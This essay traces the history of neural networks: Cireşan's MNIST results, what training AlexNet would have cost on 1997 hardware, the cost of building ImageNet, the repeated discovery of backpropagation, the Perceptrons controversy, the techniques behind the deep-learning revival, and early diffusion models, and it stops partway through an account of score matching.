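About a decade later, Cireşan, Meier and colleagues (2010), in *Deep Big Simple Neural Nets Excel on Handwritten Digit Recognition*, used new hardware to train ordinary layered networks with an old method, plain backpropagation. They used neither convolution nor the elaborate preparatory training that was popular at the time. Their largest network had 12 million weights and took 114.5 hours to train on a graphics card. It misread 35 of the 10,000 MNIST test digits, an error rate of 0.35%. The best earlier results, from more complex methods,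 were 0.39% and 0.40%.

Many researchers believed that plain networks with several layers trained badly, because the error signal shrinks as backpropagation carries it down through the layers. Cireşan and colleagues found that, for recognizing digits, such networks could work if given more training time and more data. The team made the extra data by rotating, stretching and warping the digits before every pass, so the network rarely trained on the same image twice.

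They report that the graphics card ran the network 40 times faster than the processor in the same computer. They also report that processor cores in the early days of MNIST, which LeCun and colleagues described in 1998, were at least 20 times slower than that processor. A job that took one hour on the graphics card in 2010 would therefore have taken about 800 hours on a processor in 1998.

| Result on MNIST | Time on a 2010 graphics card | Time on a 1998 processor |
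|---|---|---|
| Below 1% error | Under 2 hours | About two months |
| 0.49% error, with 1.3 million weights | 23.4 hours | About two years |
| 0.35% error, with 12 million weights | 114.5 hours | About ten years |

In 1998 a patient researcher could have got an error below 1% with a plain network, but LeCun's convolutional networks had already done that. An error of 0.49% would have been a record, but reaching it would have taken two years of uninterrupted calculation, even if the researcher had chosen the right settings at the first attempt. The most effective kind of warping also dates from 2003, so even this demonstration did not use only old methods.

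The factor of 40 probably exaggerates what graphics cards added. Cireşan and colleagues seem to have compared the card with code that did not use special processor instructions, which they say can speed up the arithmetic by at most four times. Even against code with the full fourfold gain, the card would have been ten times faster. This matters because a programmer who wanted to train large networks in 1998 could also have written faster code.

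The same group turned to convolutional networks a year later. *High-Performance Neural Networks for Visual Object Classification* (Cireşan, Meier and colleagues, 2011) reported the best published results on MNIST and on two collections of small object images, again using a graphics card. The wider field did not change course, apparently because results on small images were too easy to dismiss. The network that did change researchers' minds was trained on more than a million photographs.

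### AlexNet on a supercomputer of 1997

*ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* describes AlexNet, a network of 60 million parameters that Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton trained on 1.2 million photographs in 1,000 categories. Its design was close to that of LeCun's 1998 network, which had only 60,000 parameters. In the 2012 ImageNet contest, the right category was missing from AlexNet's five best guesses for 15.3% of the images, compared with 26.2% for the runner-up.

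The winning entry averaged the answers of several networks. A single network had an error rate of about 18% and would still have won easily, so it is fair to count the training of only one. Training one took five to six days on two Nvidia GTX 580 graphics cards, which sold for about $500 each when new.

OpenAI's *AlexNet to AlphaGo Zero* estimates AlexNet's training compute from the hardware. Two graphics cards, each with a top speed of 1.58 × 10^12 operations a second, perform about 5 × 10^17 operations in 5.5 days at an assumed 33% of that speed. Dive into Deep Learning's *AlexNet and Learned Image Representations* counts the network's operations instead. One image takes about 10^9 multiplications, each with an addition, and training triples the number of operations. Ninety passes through 1.2 million images therefore take about 6.5 × 10^17 operations, which is close enough to the first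 estimate for this purpose.

In 1997 the fastest computer in the world was ASCI Red, at Sandia National Laboratories in New Mexico. It had about 9,000 Pentium Pro processors, a top speed of about 1.8 × 10^12 operations a second and a price of roughly $50 million. For ordinary processors OpenAI assumes that a program reaches 17% of top speed. On that assumption, ASCI Red would have trained AlexNet in

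5 × 10^17 / (0.17 × 1.8 × 10^12) ≈ 1.6 million seconds,

or 19 days.

An efficiency of 17% may be too high. Krizhevsky and colleagues corrected their network after every 128 images, so about 70 of ASCI Red's processors would have had to share the work on each image. To finish in 19 days, the machine would have had to make a correction every two seconds, each time combining adjustments to 60 million parameters from processors throughout the building. At 1% efficiency, training would have taken 320 days. Larger groups of images would have made the work easier to divide, but the programmers would have had to check whether the network still learned well.

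In 1997, only one institution had enough computing power to train AlexNet once, and the time needed is very uncertain. The US government had bought that institution's machine, ASCI Red, to simulate nuclear weapons after it stopped testing them underground, and weapons scientists had priority in using it. A nineteen-day training run would have used about $500,000 of the purchase price, assuming the machine lasted five years. A search with twenty such runs would have occupied it for more than a year.

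A university group would have used the same kind of processor as ASCI Red, which had thousands of them, and offices, which had millions. At the same efficiency, one processor would have needed about 470 years.

### What a research group could afford

The gap between what was possible and what a group could afford was not always so wide. Epoch AI simulated the largest training run possible with the type of graphics card used for AlexNet. In the simulation, 16 million cards could perform 10^26 operations in three months while staying above 80% of their achievable speed. That is about the scale of GPT-4, OpenAI's 2023 language model, and 200 million times the compute used for AlexNet. The cards alone would have cost about $5 billion.

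Some of the simulation's inputs, such as the network delays between machines, are guesses. No one in 2012 had a reason to spend $5 billion on such a run, or had the model design and enough prepared text to make use of it. The result is mainly useful for comparison with 1997. At 17% efficiency, ASCI Red could have trained AlexNet about five times in three months, so AlexNet was close to the limit of the best machine of 1997. By 2012, training AlexNet took a tiny fraction of the computation that was possible, and a student could do it on $1,000 worth of graphics cards.

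Between those dates, the price of a machine able to train AlexNet in about three weeks or less fell from $50 million to $1,000. It fell by a factor of 50,000 in 15 years, equivalent to halving roughly every year. If the fall was steady, such a machine would have cost $100,000 by about 2006, which a good research grant could afford.

Graphics cards account for part of the fall. Dive into Deep Learning puts the top speed of the GTX 580 at eight times that of a four-core processor of the same period, and estimates that AlexNet would have taken well over a month to train without the cards. Understanding AI gives a speed-up in the hundreds. The smaller figure is more relevant to what a determined group could have done, because it compares both kinds of chip at their best. On that basis, sixteen ordinary computers could have replaced AlexNet's two cards if their programs had been equally efficient,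 though this would have been inconvenient and more expensive in 2012.

*Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning* (Sevilla, Heim and colleagues, 2022) compiles the training compute of more than a hundred notable systems. From 1952 to 2010, training compute doubled about every 21 months, close to the pace at which chips improved. The paper's trend line passes through roughly 10^12 FLOP in 1997, and AlexNet used about 500,000 times as much.

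At the efficiency assumed above, a single Pentium Pro could have performed 10^12 operations in about eight hours. In a month, it could have performed almost 90 times as many to train a network. Typical projects therefore seem to have used much less computing than researchers could afford, which suggests that researchers would have trained larger networks if they had been more interested in them.

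Some of that slack is only apparent, because Sevilla and colleagues count only the final training run of each system, and the earlier trials could easily have taken ten times as long. Their trend line before 2010 is also based on only 19 systems, and individual systems lie far from it. TD-Gammon, for example, used about a hundred times the compute that the trend implies for 1992. But even if researchers had fully used a factor of 90, training AlexNet would still have required more than 5,000 times the compute that a desktop computer could provide.

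After about 2010, the compute researchers used began doubling every six months, much faster than chips were improving, because they were buying more machines, running them for longer and moving to graphics cards. Good results attracted money for more compute, so the amount used depended partly on interest in the idea. Extra researchers in the 1990s might have raised some of that money earlier, though they would have needed convincing results first.

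Better techniques would also have reduced the computing required. By 2019, improved designs could reach AlexNet's accuracy with 44 times less training compute. About 130 office computers from 1997 could then have trained such a network in a month, if they could have split the work without losing efficiency. At $2,000 each, they would have cost about $260,000. A large laboratory could have afforded that, but it would also have needed the 2019 designs, which researchers found with the help of thousands of experiments on much faster machines.

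### A million labelled photographs

All these calculations assume that someone in 1997 had the photographs. Krizhevsky and colleagues note that until shortly before their paper, labelled image collections held only tens of thousands of images, and that even 1.2 million were not enough to stop their network from memorising its training set. They countered this with dropout and with shifted, mirrored and slightly recoloured copies of the photographs. They write that without the shifted and mirrored copies, they would have had to use a much smaller network.

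For speech, Ellis and Morgan found a balance of 25 training examples per parameter. At that ratio, AlexNet's 60 million parameters would have required 1.5 billion examples, but it was trained on 1.2 million photographs, or one for every 50 parameters. The ratio was not a general law, since it described one kind of network with limited training time, but a researcher in 1999 who used it as a guide would have thought AlexNet far too large for its data.

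Fei-Fei Li's group made ImageNet between 2007 and 2009. They took their categories from WordNet, a database of English words, found candidate photographs with web image searches and asked people to confirm what each one showed. Li first planned to hire Princeton undergraduates for the labelling, but she and her student Jia Deng calculated that it would take more than 18 years, even with a streamlined procedure.

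Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where anyone can pay strangers to do small tasks, cut that to two years. Three people looked at each of the 14 million images in the final collection. According to Understanding AI, which draws on Li's memoir, the work strained the laboratory's finances throughout those two years.

Understanding AI concludes that collecting the images would have been hugely expensive before Google and Mechanical Turk. A rough estimate for 1997 is around a million dollars for the 1.2 million photographs that AlexNet used. If people had to reject nine candidates for each one they kept, and three people spent two seconds each checking every candidate, the checking would have taken 20,000 hours, or $200,000 at $10 an hour. Storing the chosen images at AlexNet's resolution takes 236 gigabytes, which would have cost about $24,000 in 1997.

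Finding the photographs would have been harder. Google's image search did not open until 2001, few people owned digital cameras, and the web of 1997 was small. A project could have scanned prints from picture agencies and private albums. At 50 cents each, 1.2 million scans would have cost $600,000, or more if the project also had to scan photographs it later rejected. These prices are guesses, and any of them could be wrong by a factor of three. They still suggest that a government agency could have afforded such a dataset but an ordinary vision laboratory could not.

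The lack of a large dataset may have been partly a result of neglect, because researchers can make a dataset themselves if they want it badly enough, and hardly anyone wanted this one. A mentor told Li in 2007 that she had taken the idea too far. "Pre-ImageNet, people did not believe in data," Li said later. She was not working on neural networks, so the dataset came from outside that field. If more people had been working on neural networks, they might have asked for it sooner, because large networks memorise small datasets and their designers notice the shortage first.

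ImageNet took three years after its release to have its effect. It appeared as a poster at a 2009 conference, and support vector machines, the leading rival to neural networks, won the first two ImageNet contests, in 2010 and 2011, with only small improvements. Fewer teams entered the second contest than the first. By then, any group with a good graphics card could train a large neural network, but no team had yet won the contest with one.

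If ImageNet was the last input to become available, extra researchers using the methods of the time could have brought AlexNet forward by at most three years. CUDA had been available since 2007, and suitable cards followed soon after. An organisation with a few million dollars and enough faith in neural networks to spend it on them could have assembled the photographs and rented the machines in the late 1990s, some fifteen years before AlexNet. It would still have had to discover how to train such a large network on so few images, using machines that allowed only a handful of attempts a year.

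## Missing techniques and missing researchers in the history of neural networks

AlexNet depended on backpropagation, which several people discovered before other researchers took notice. Its backward sweep finds the slope of the loss for every weight at once, using about twice as much computation as running the network forwards. The obvious alternative is to change one weight slightly and run the network again to see how the loss changes, which takes a separate run for every weight. For LeCun's 1989 network of 9,760 weights, this would have taken about 3,000 times as long, increasing the training time from three days to 27 years.

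### The discoveries of backpropagation

By about 1960, engineers who planned the paths of aircraft and missiles had a method closely related to backpropagation. They wanted to know how the steering at each moment affected the quantity they wanted to minimize, such as flight time or fuel use. They started at the end of the flight and worked backwards, calculating how much a small change in position or speed at each moment would have altered that quantity. Backpropagation does the same calculation with layers in place of moments and weights in place of steering.

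Seppo Linnainmaa, a Finnish student, published the general method behind backpropagation in his 1970 master's thesis. The thesis, written in Finnish, was about how rounding errors build up in long calculations, and hardly anyone cited it before the 2010s.

Paul Werbos, a doctoral student at Harvard, applied the idea to neural networks in about 1971. *Notes for a talk on the history of neural networks* (Liu, 2024) describes the ten years he then took to publish it. His thesis committee doubted that it would work. By Werbos's account, one member was Larry Ho, co-author of a standard textbook on the control problems just described. Marvin Minsky, a founder of artificial intelligence at MIT, declined to support the idea. Werbos then wrote a simpler version, which the committee called too trivial for a Harvard doctorate. In 1974, the committee finally accepted a thesis that used the method to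 forecast political change. A specialist in pattern recognition received a copy the next year and lost it among other papers.

David Rumelhart, a psychologist in San Diego, worked out backpropagation again in 1982 while trying to extend a rule for training a single layer. According to Stanford HAI's *From Brain to Machine* (2024), which draws on Rumelhart's colleague Jay McClelland, Hinton had suggested choosing a measure of error and deriving a procedure to reduce it. Yet Hinton expected backpropagation to get stuck, and spent about three years on a rival method, the Boltzmann machine, before seriously trying backpropagation. McClelland accepts that others had also found backpropagation, and thinks Rumelhart and Hinton won people over in 1986 by demonstrating what it could do.

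### Why the first generation missed it

At least three groups tried to train networks with more than one layer in the 1960s: Rosenblatt's at Cornell, Bernard Widrow and Ted Hoff's at Stanford University, and Charles Rosen's at the Stanford Research Institute. They could all train one layer, but none found a good way to train two. Widrow later said that "we would have given our eye teeth to come up with something like backprop".

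Liu ranks six guesses at the reason, from most to least likely: bad luck, a mistaken picture of real neurons, a habit of treating learning as the construction of logical functions, distrust of gradient descent, a wish to match digital computers, and a wish to avoid cybernetics, the study of feedback and control.

The three groups may all have failed through bad luck. If each had an even chance of success during the decade, and the chances were independent, all three would fail one time in eight. But the groups made the same mistake, which suggests a common cause. They used neurons that were either on or off, because biologists thought that real neurons worked that way. A slight change to a weight usually leaves such a neuron's output unchanged, so the slope is zero and gradient descent can't determine how to adjust the weight. Minsky told Werbos in the 1970s that real neurons were either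 on or off, and Hinton's students said the same in the 1980s when they refused to program backpropagation. The habit of thinking in logical functions and the wish to match digital computers would also have led people to on-off neurons, so it is hard to tell these three explanations apart.

The belief about neurons can't be the whole explanation, because researchers already had most of the parts they needed. Rosenblatt's 1962 book discusses neurons with continuous outputs, and Widrow and Hoff had trained their single layer by gradient descent on a smooth measure of error.

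Distrust of gradient descent is the only guess that involves computing power. The method can stop in a local minimum, a dip in the loss that is not the lowest point. Minsky and Hinton both thought this would ruin backpropagation. In large networks most such dips are nearly as good as the lowest one, but researchers learned this from experiments that needed more computing power than anyone had in 1965.

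Even so, a first trial would have taken little work or computing time. Hinton programmed his in a weekend. It used eight inputs, three neurons in the middle and eight outputs, and the error fell to zero. A thousand passes through its eight examples take about three million operations, or half a minute on a large computer of the early 1960s. The chain rule, the mathematics behind the method, dates from the seventeenth century. Researchers could therefore have found backpropagation at least twenty years before 1986.

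More researchers might not have found backpropagation any sooner. Many people worked on neural networks in the 1960s and missed it, while Linnainmaa and Werbos found it in the early 1970s, when few people were still in the field. More people with the same beliefs about neurons would probably have missed it too. A more receptive audience for Werbos and a few researchers with different training would have helped more.

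Liu doubts that the delay mattered much and asks what anyone could have made with backpropagation in the 1970s. They could probably have made a digit reader. Training LeCun's 1989 digit reader took about 6.5 × 10^10 operations, which the CDC 7600, the fastest computer of 1970, could have done in about two hours. If backpropagation had been discovered earlier, the revival of 1986 might therefore have come a decade or more earlier. But training AlexNet took almost eight million times as much computation, so backpropagation alone would not have made the take-off of 2012 come sooner.

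### The *Perceptrons* controversy

Werbos had few researchers to convince in the 1970s because most had left the field. The usual explanation for why they left is *Perceptrons*, the 1969 book in which Minsky and Seymour Papert proved limits on what single-layer networks can compute. The best-known function these networks can't compute is "exclusive or", which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true. A single-layer network with two inputs can only separate true cases from false ones with a straight line. If the four possible inputs are the corners of a square, the two true cases lie at opposite corners, so no straight line separates them from the two false ones.

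This point in the book cannot have surprised specialists. As Liu points out, Warren McCulloch and Walter Pitts had shown in 1943 that networks with more layers can compute any logical function. The unsolved problem was how to train them. The decline had also begun before 1969. In 1961, a colleague at the Stanford Research Institute warned the computer scientist Nils Nilsson that working on neural networks could damage his reputation. Michael Arbib, another early researcher, recalls that funding and fashion had already shifted away from neural networks by the time the book appeared.

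*A Sociological Study of the Official History of the Perceptrons Controversy* (Olazaran, 1996) examines the account in which Minsky and Papert showed that neural networks were a dead end. The sociologist Mikel Olazaran, who interviewed many of the participants, attributes this account to the rise of symbolic AI, whose supporters needed to justify their claim to money and authority. In symbolic AI, programs manipulate symbols by explicit rules. Papert (1988) does not claim to be neutral and calls the standard history a romantic story in which he has a role.

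In *Historical Sociology of Neural Network Research*, Olazaran (1991) treats the winning side's technical superiority as a result of how a controversy ends, never as a reason it ends that way. This method rules out the possibility that people left because the networks worked badly, though the failures at Stanford and the Stanford Research Institute suggest that many did. Widrow turned to single-neuron filters for telephone lines, Hoff went to Intel and helped invent the microprocessor, and Rosen's group took up symbolic AI. McCulloch and Pitts died in 1969 and Rosenblatt in 1971.

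Funding also favoured symbolic AI, although sources disagree about what the commonly cited 75% figure measures. Cardon, Cointet and Mazières (2018) write in *Neurons Spike Back* that a small circle of symbolic researchers received 75% of what the US defence research agency ARPA and the Air Force spent on AI from 1964 to 1974. Olazaran cites the same source as they do but gives 75% as ARPA's share of all American funding for AI. On either reading, the largest funder mostly backed symbolic AI.

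The 1970s therefore look like the cycle in which poor results drive people out and their absence keeps the results poor. The cycle ended in 1986, and researchers quickly joined the field. Olazaran reports that 1,500 people attended the first big neural-network conference in 1987 and 2,200 the second a year later. The field's new international society had 3,500 members by 1989. ARPA, by then called DARPA, approved $33 million over 28 months, far less than the $390 million over eight years that its own study had proposed. By the end of 1990, about 300 companies were selling neural-network products. Researchers were therefore plentiful for several years, but they still did not find or adopt most of the techniques that later made deep networks work.

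### The techniques behind the revival

Deep networks were hard to train mainly because the error signal faded as it passed back through the layers. Backpropagation multiplies the signal by the slope of each neuron's activation function. The smooth, S-shaped functions of the 1980s had a slope of at most a quarter, so ten layers could shrink the signal to a millionth of its size, and the first layers would hardly learn. Schmidhuber (2019), in *Deep Learning*, credits his student Sepp Hochreiter with identifying the problem in 1991.

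A rectified unit largely avoids the vanishing-gradient problem. It outputs zero if its input is negative and otherwise outputs the input unchanged, so its slope is 1 whenever it is active. Kunihiko Fukushima used such units in 1969, in a vision network whose connections he designed by hand. Researchers adopted them around 2010, about 40 years later, though it is fairer to count from 1986, when people began to train layered networks with backpropagation.

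Krizhevsky and colleagues compared the two kinds of neuron in a small network trained on small photographs, and the network reached the same training error about six times faster with rectified units. If computers double in speed every two years, that speedup equals about five years of hardware progress. Some benefit was possible even on older machines, since Karpathy's version of the 1989 network also improved with rectified units and dropout, although he changed both at once and trained for longer. Rectified units are therefore the best candidate for a technique that neglect delayed. However, their main advantage grows with depth, and few people in 1990 had the computing power to train deep networks.

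Better initial weights also address this difficulty. Each neuron adds up many weighted inputs, so the signal shrinks at every layer if the random initial weights are too small and grows if they are too large. Weights half the right size reduce the signal to about a thousandth after ten layers. For a neuron with n inputs, the signal keeps its size if the weights have a variance of 1/n. LeCun and colleagues recommended this rule in 1998. In 2010 Xavier Glorot and Yoshua Bengio adjusted it so that the error signal passed back through the layers also keeps its size.

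Anyone could have checked the rule by sending random numbers through untrained layers and measuring the outputs. With five layers of a thousand neurons each, this takes ten million operations, or about a second on a 1990 Intel processor. Slow computers therefore probably don't explain why there was no good rule until 1998.

Hinton and colleagues introduced layer-by-layer pretraining in 2006. The first layer learns to model the data without labels, the next learns to model the first layer's output, and so on. Backpropagation then adjusts the whole network from this better starting point. Schmidhuber reports that he used a similar method in 1991 for recurrent networks, which process sequences, and that by 1993 it had solved tasks of more than 1,000 successive steps. His method compressed the predictable parts of a sequence, so it is weak evidence that anyone could have trained deep networks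 on photographs at the time.

Pretraining turned out to be unnecessary for neural networks to take off. Cireşan, Schmidhuber and colleagues set their 2010 record on handwritten digits without it, using plain backpropagation and a graphics card. For a few years, pretraining had partly made up for slow computers and scarce labelled data, and it gave researchers a reason to try deep networks again.

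Dropout, introduced in 2012, is the least convincing example of a neglected technique. It helps keep large networks like AlexNet from memorising their training examples, but it also roughly doubles the number of training passes, so it would not have been worthwhile for someone with a small network and a slow machine.

| Technique | Problem it addresses | First published | Widely used | Visible on earlier machines? |
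|---|---|---|---|---|
| Backpropagation | No good way to train several layers | 1970; for neural networks, about 1982 | 1986 | Yes, in tiny networks |
| Rectified units | Error signal fades between layers | 1969 | About 2010 | Partly; the gain grows with depth |
| Scaled initial weights | Signals shrink or grow between layers | 1998, improved in 2010 | After 2010 | Yes, even without training |
| Layer-by-layer pretraining | Poor starting weights | 1991 for sequences, 2006 for layered networks | 2006 to about 2011 | For some sequences |
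| Dropout | Network memorises its examples | 2012 | 2012 | Hardly; it helps large networks most |

Researchers may have been missing only a little information. *Ten Hard Problems in Artificial Intelligence We Must Get Right* (Leech, Garfinkel and colleagues, 2024) cites a calculation that a person who knew the standard practice of 2011 would have needed only 1,032 more bits, about as much as a 129-letter sentence, to build a more accurate ImageNet network than AlexNet. But a short recipe can still take a long time to find, because almost every other recipe of the same length is useless.

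If 2,000 people worked on neural networks from 1988 to 1995, during and after the boom of the late 1980s, they put in 14,000 person-years. A computer-vision researcher told Cardon and colleagues that only five laboratories knew how to train these networks during the later period of disfavour. If each had ten people, they put in 300 person-years between 2006 and 2012, and with the few who joined them they produced or revived most of the techniques in the table. Both head counts are guesses, and many of the people at the early conferences were newcomers or salesmen. The five laboratories also had some of the field's most experienced researchers. Still, a difference of almost fifty to one in person-years suggests that faster machines and larger datasets made each researcher much more likely to succeed, partly because the techniques solve problems that appear only in networks too big for the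 computers of 1990.

### Papers and reputation after 1995

Liu (2024), in *A Scrapbook of Neural Network Lores*, remarks that neural-network research went quiet between 1990 and 2010 without any public quarrel like the one over *Perceptrons*. Publication counts don't show a collapse. Cardon and colleagues searched Web of Science, a database of academic articles, and found 106,278 articles using neural-network terms and 65,522 using symbolic AI terms. In their chart of academic influence, neural networks overtake symbolic AI in the mid-1990s, early in the period Liu describes.

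The chart is a poor measure of how many people were working on the method. It counts the publications that these articles cite, and the articles run up to February 2018, so a neglected paper from 1997 counts if deep-learning researchers cited it twenty years later. The ratio would also rise if symbolic AI shrank faster than neural network research, as it may have done after the market for its products collapsed. The search term "artificial neural network" also picks up papers by engineers and chemists who used small networks as a tool and never tried to improve them.

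Cardon and colleagues' interviews give a different picture. They write that from 1995 to 2007 institutional support was very rare and conferences refused papers on neural networks. The group around Hinton, LeCun and Bengio depended on the Canadian Institute for Advanced Research. One interviewee remembers that nobody wanted to have lunch with LeCun when he visited their laboratory. These accounts come from three French researchers who took part in the revival and had reason to remember the opposition as unfair. Schmidhuber's group in Switzerland also had its own grants, so the isolated researchers did not all belong to one group. Most likely, people kept using neural networks while research on the method lost people and, above all, standing.

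Much of that standing went to support vector machines, which appeared in 1992. In the simplest case, a support vector machine separates two categories with the boundary that leaves the widest gap between them. Its loss is convex, meaning bowl-shaped, so training is certain to reach the lowest point. Neural networks have no such guarantee, and reviewers held this against them. LeCun called this attitude "convexitis". After the main machine-learning conference turned down the group's papers in 2007, its members held their own meeting at a Vancouver hotel, where LeCun gave a talk asking who was afraid of non-convex losses.

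The reviewers' preference for support vector machines was reasonable as long as datasets stayed small. Support vector machines did very well on them, and by one interviewee's account LeCun's ten-layer network only matched that performance. LeCun replied that there wasn't much data. More data weakens the case for support vector machines, because the standard version compares every pair of examples. That means about 53 million comparisons for the 7,291 digits of 1989 and 1.4 trillion for AlexNet's 1.2 million photographs. Simpler versions avoid these comparisons but rely more on hand-designed features.

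Other objections to neural networks were wholly or partly mistaken. Leech and colleagues list the beliefs that deep networks would get stuck in local minima and that large ones would inevitably memorise their data. In 1986, critics told Terry Sejnowski that NETtalk, a network that learned to pronounce English, could not possibly work on new words because it had 18,629 weights, but it did. The worry about memorising was justified for photographs, though, as Krizhevsky and colleagues found with AlexNet.

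Good results did not always attract researchers. Liu quotes an interview in which Lukas Biewald recalls the computer scientist Daphne Koller saying, perhaps in 2003, that neural networks were the best method for reading handwriting but too makeshift to be worth studying. Peter Norvig, later a research director at Google, replies that engineers had tuned such systems to individual digits. This exchange is the clearest sign that reputation, as well as performance, kept researchers away. Researchers came quickly after the take-off. Leech and colleagues report that the number of papers on neural networks grew thirty-fold between 2010 and 2020, doubling about every two years.

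### The accounts of Hinton, LeCun and Schmidhuber

Three of the people who kept working on neural networks have explained the long wait, and each had something to gain from the explanation.

| Participant | What held neural networks back | Stake in the story |
|---|---|---|
| Hinton | Datasets thousands of times too small, computers millions of times too slow, badly chosen initial weights and the wrong kind of neuron | Co-author of the 1986 paper, of pretraining and of AlexNet |
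| LeCun | Software that few people could write, and a bad reputation | Pioneer of convolutional networks, whose papers reviewers refused |
| Schmidhuber | Computers about a million times slower per dollar than today's | Claims to have published many of the main ideas by 1991 |

Schmidhuber's figure covers the whole period since 1991, and much of the gain came after AlexNet. If the gain was steady until 2019, when the essay first appeared, computing became about 30,000 times cheaper between 1991 and 2012. Blaming the computers suits his larger claim that the ideas were complete in 1991. But his own history also contains signs of neglect. He writes that few people were interested in the work at the time and that reviewers rejected the first paper on long short-term memory in 1995. He adds that computing had to become a thousand times cheaper before that network could take over machine translation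 in 2016, so friendlier reviewers would not have brought this success forward by much.

LeCun points to a lack of available software. In the early 1990s a group that wanted to train a convolutional network had to write its own tools, and AT&T, which owned Bell Labs, did not let LeCun's group give theirs away. Norvig remembers a similar problem at Berkeley, where Hinton described neural networks in about 1981. The students had nothing to download, so they built everything themselves. They ran their first real problem for two days without success and gave up. Rumelhart worked out backpropagation a year after that date, so either Norvig's memory is slightly off or the students were using a slower method. Norvig attributes most of the later success to computing power and calls the new neurons and dropout small things.

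LeCun has also played down the new techniques. According to one of Cardon and colleagues' interviewees, when AlexNet's results appeared in 2012, Fei-Fei Li asked LeCun whether such networks differed from those he had invented in the 1980s, and he answered that they were exactly the same. AlexNet did share their basic design, but it also used rectified units and dropout, which the earlier networks lacked.

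The three accounts agree less than those of independent witnesses would. Where the people giving them blame slow computers or hostile reviewers, they also make themselves look better. Hinton's remarks about initial weights and neurons deserve more trust because they concern mistakes that he and his colleagues made. Correcting the initial weights would have taken a little algebra and a second of computing time, and thousands of people could have done it in the late 1980s.

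## Diffusion models from 2015 to 2020, and their later revival for text

Diffusion models started with most of the advantages that neural networks had lacked. When Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues published the method in March 2015, AlexNet was more than two years old, a strong graphics card cost about $1,000, and thousands of people knew how to train large networks. Slow computers therefore explain the delay over the next five years less well than they explain the delay to neural networks in the 1990s.

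### How a diffusion model works

A diffusion model is built around a procedure that destroys an image in many small steps. Let x₀ be the image, with each pixel's brightness scaled to lie between −1 and 1. Step t shrinks the previous image slightly and adds a little noise:

xₜ = √(1 − βₜ) xₜ₋₁ + √βₜ z

Here z is fresh random noise, drawn for each pixel from a bell curve with mean 0 and variance 1, and the small number βₜ sets how much of it the step adds. Shrinking the old pixel values at each step keeps the values from growing as the noise builds up.

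Adding bell-curve noise many times gives the same result as adding a larger amount once, so a program can jump straight to any step:

xₜ = √aₜ x₀ + √(1 − aₜ) ε, where aₜ = (1 − β₁)(1 − β₂)…(1 − βₜ)

Ho and colleagues used 1,000 steps, with β rising evenly from 0.0001 to 0.02. With these values, √aₜ is 0.28 after 500 steps and 0.006 after 1,000, so almost nothing of the original image is left at the end.

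A neural network learns to remove the noise one step at a time. Many slightly cleaner images could have led to the same noisy one, so the network has to predict a range of them. If the steps are small enough, this range is also close to a bell curve, a result Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues took from a 1949 paper by William Feller. The network then only has to predict the curve's mean for each pixel, and perhaps its width. With a few large steps, the possible images would vary too much for a bell curve to describe them.

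In the 2020 version, the network sees the noisy image and the step number and predicts the noise ε. Training picks an image and a step at random, adds the noise, and adjusts the weights to reduce

‖ε − ε̂(xₜ, t)‖²,

the squared difference between the actual noise and the prediction ε̂. Suppose a pixel has brightness 0.5, the noise is 1 and aₜ is 0.64. The noisy pixel is then 0.8 × 0.5 + 0.6 × 1 = 1.0. If the network predicts noise of 0.9, its squared error is 0.01.

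To generate an image, the program starts with pure noise and applies the following update for every step from the last to the first:

xₜ₋₁ = (xₜ − βₜ ε̂ / √(1 − aₜ)) / √(1 − βₜ) + σₜ z

It removes a little of the predicted noise and adds a smaller amount of fresh noise, of size σₜ. An appendix to *Tackling the Generative Learning Trilemma with Denoising Diffusion GANs* (2021) shows that this is the same as predicting the finished image and then taking one step towards it. In the example above, the predicted noise implies a clean pixel value of (1.0 − 0.6 × 0.9) / 0.8 = 0.575.

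### What the 2015 model could do

Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues already used 1,000 steps for most of their images. They trained the model by maximising a lower bound on the log-likelihood, which measures how probable a set of images is under the model. They also released their code, so others could have started from a working program.

On the MNIST digits, the diffusion model had an estimated log-likelihood of 317 bits, compared with 325 for a generative adversarial network, the method that soon dominated image generation. The difference was only about twice its statistical uncertainty. On "dead leaves", artificial pictures of overlapping circles, the diffusion model set a record. It could also fill in a missing square in a photograph of tree bark, continuing a crack across the gap.

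Photographs of objects were harder. The team used CIFAR-10, a collection of colour photographs, 32 pixels square, in ten categories such as trucks and frogs. Sohl-Dickstein told Quanta Magazine that you had to squint to see a coloured blob as a truck. He was still excited, because the blobs had far more structure than anything he had produced before. Bain Capital Ventures' *Diffusion Without Tears* also calls the pictures impressive for 2015. But they looked worse than the output of adversarial networks and took much longer to make.

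### The pull of adversarial networks

*Generative Adversarial Networks* (2014) describes two networks that train against each other. A generator turns random numbers into an image, and a discriminator classifies images as real or generated. Each improves by exploiting the other's mistakes. A trained generator makes an image in one pass, whereas the diffusion model needed a thousand.

Adversarial networks were unstable to train, and a generator could settle on producing only a few kinds of image that fooled the discriminator. Quanta Magazine gives the example of a network that sees many kinds of animal in training and then draws only dogs. Diffusion models don't have this problem, but a researcher comparing images from the two methods in 2016 would still have had good reason to choose adversarial networks.

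Few people continued the work on diffusion. *Generative Modeling by Estimating Gradients of the Data Distribution* (Song and Ermon, 2019) discusses two closely related methods from 2017, infusion training and variational walkback, and says that they tended to produce blurry images. The 2015 paper and the two from 2017 have ten different authors between them. Other people may have tried the method without publishing, but ten is very few for a period when adversarial networks were attracting so much interest.

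Sohl-Dickstein, who invented diffusion models, also worked on other subjects. His slides with colleagues for a 2015 workshop in Kyoto covered only diffusion. By March 2017 he was at Google Brain, and their slides for a talk that month also listed projects on magnetism models, Monte Carlo methods and the statistical physics of neural networks. A later biography from ICLR, a machine-learning conference, credits him with the invention but gives his recent subjects as the theory of large networks, learned training methods and the abilities of language models.

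Song and Ermon also describe the 2015 method as "not very scalable", because they say it has to simulate thousands of steps during training. This simulation was avoidable, because the bound in the 2015 paper is a sum with one term per step, and each term requires only the clean image and one noisy copy. A program can therefore train on one randomly chosen step at a time. If specialists in 2019 still thought the full simulation was necessary, the method's reputation may have been worse than it deserved.

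### The separate route through score matching

Song and Ermon reached almost the same method from another direction. They trained a network to estimate the score, which is the slope of the logarithm of the probability density:

s(x) = ∇ log p(x)

For an image, the score gives the change to each pixel that would make the whole picture more probable. Aapo Hyvärinen published a way to learn scores in 2005, but it was too slow for large networks.

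Pascal Vincent found a much cheaper way in 2010. If x̃ is a copy of the image x with noise of standard deviation σ, a network can learn the score of the noisy images by predicting (x − x̃)/σ². This quantity points from the noisy image back to the clean one, so learning to remove noise and learning the score are the same task. The score can then guide a random walk called Langevin dynamics, which repeatedly moves an image a small distance along the score and adds a little noise:

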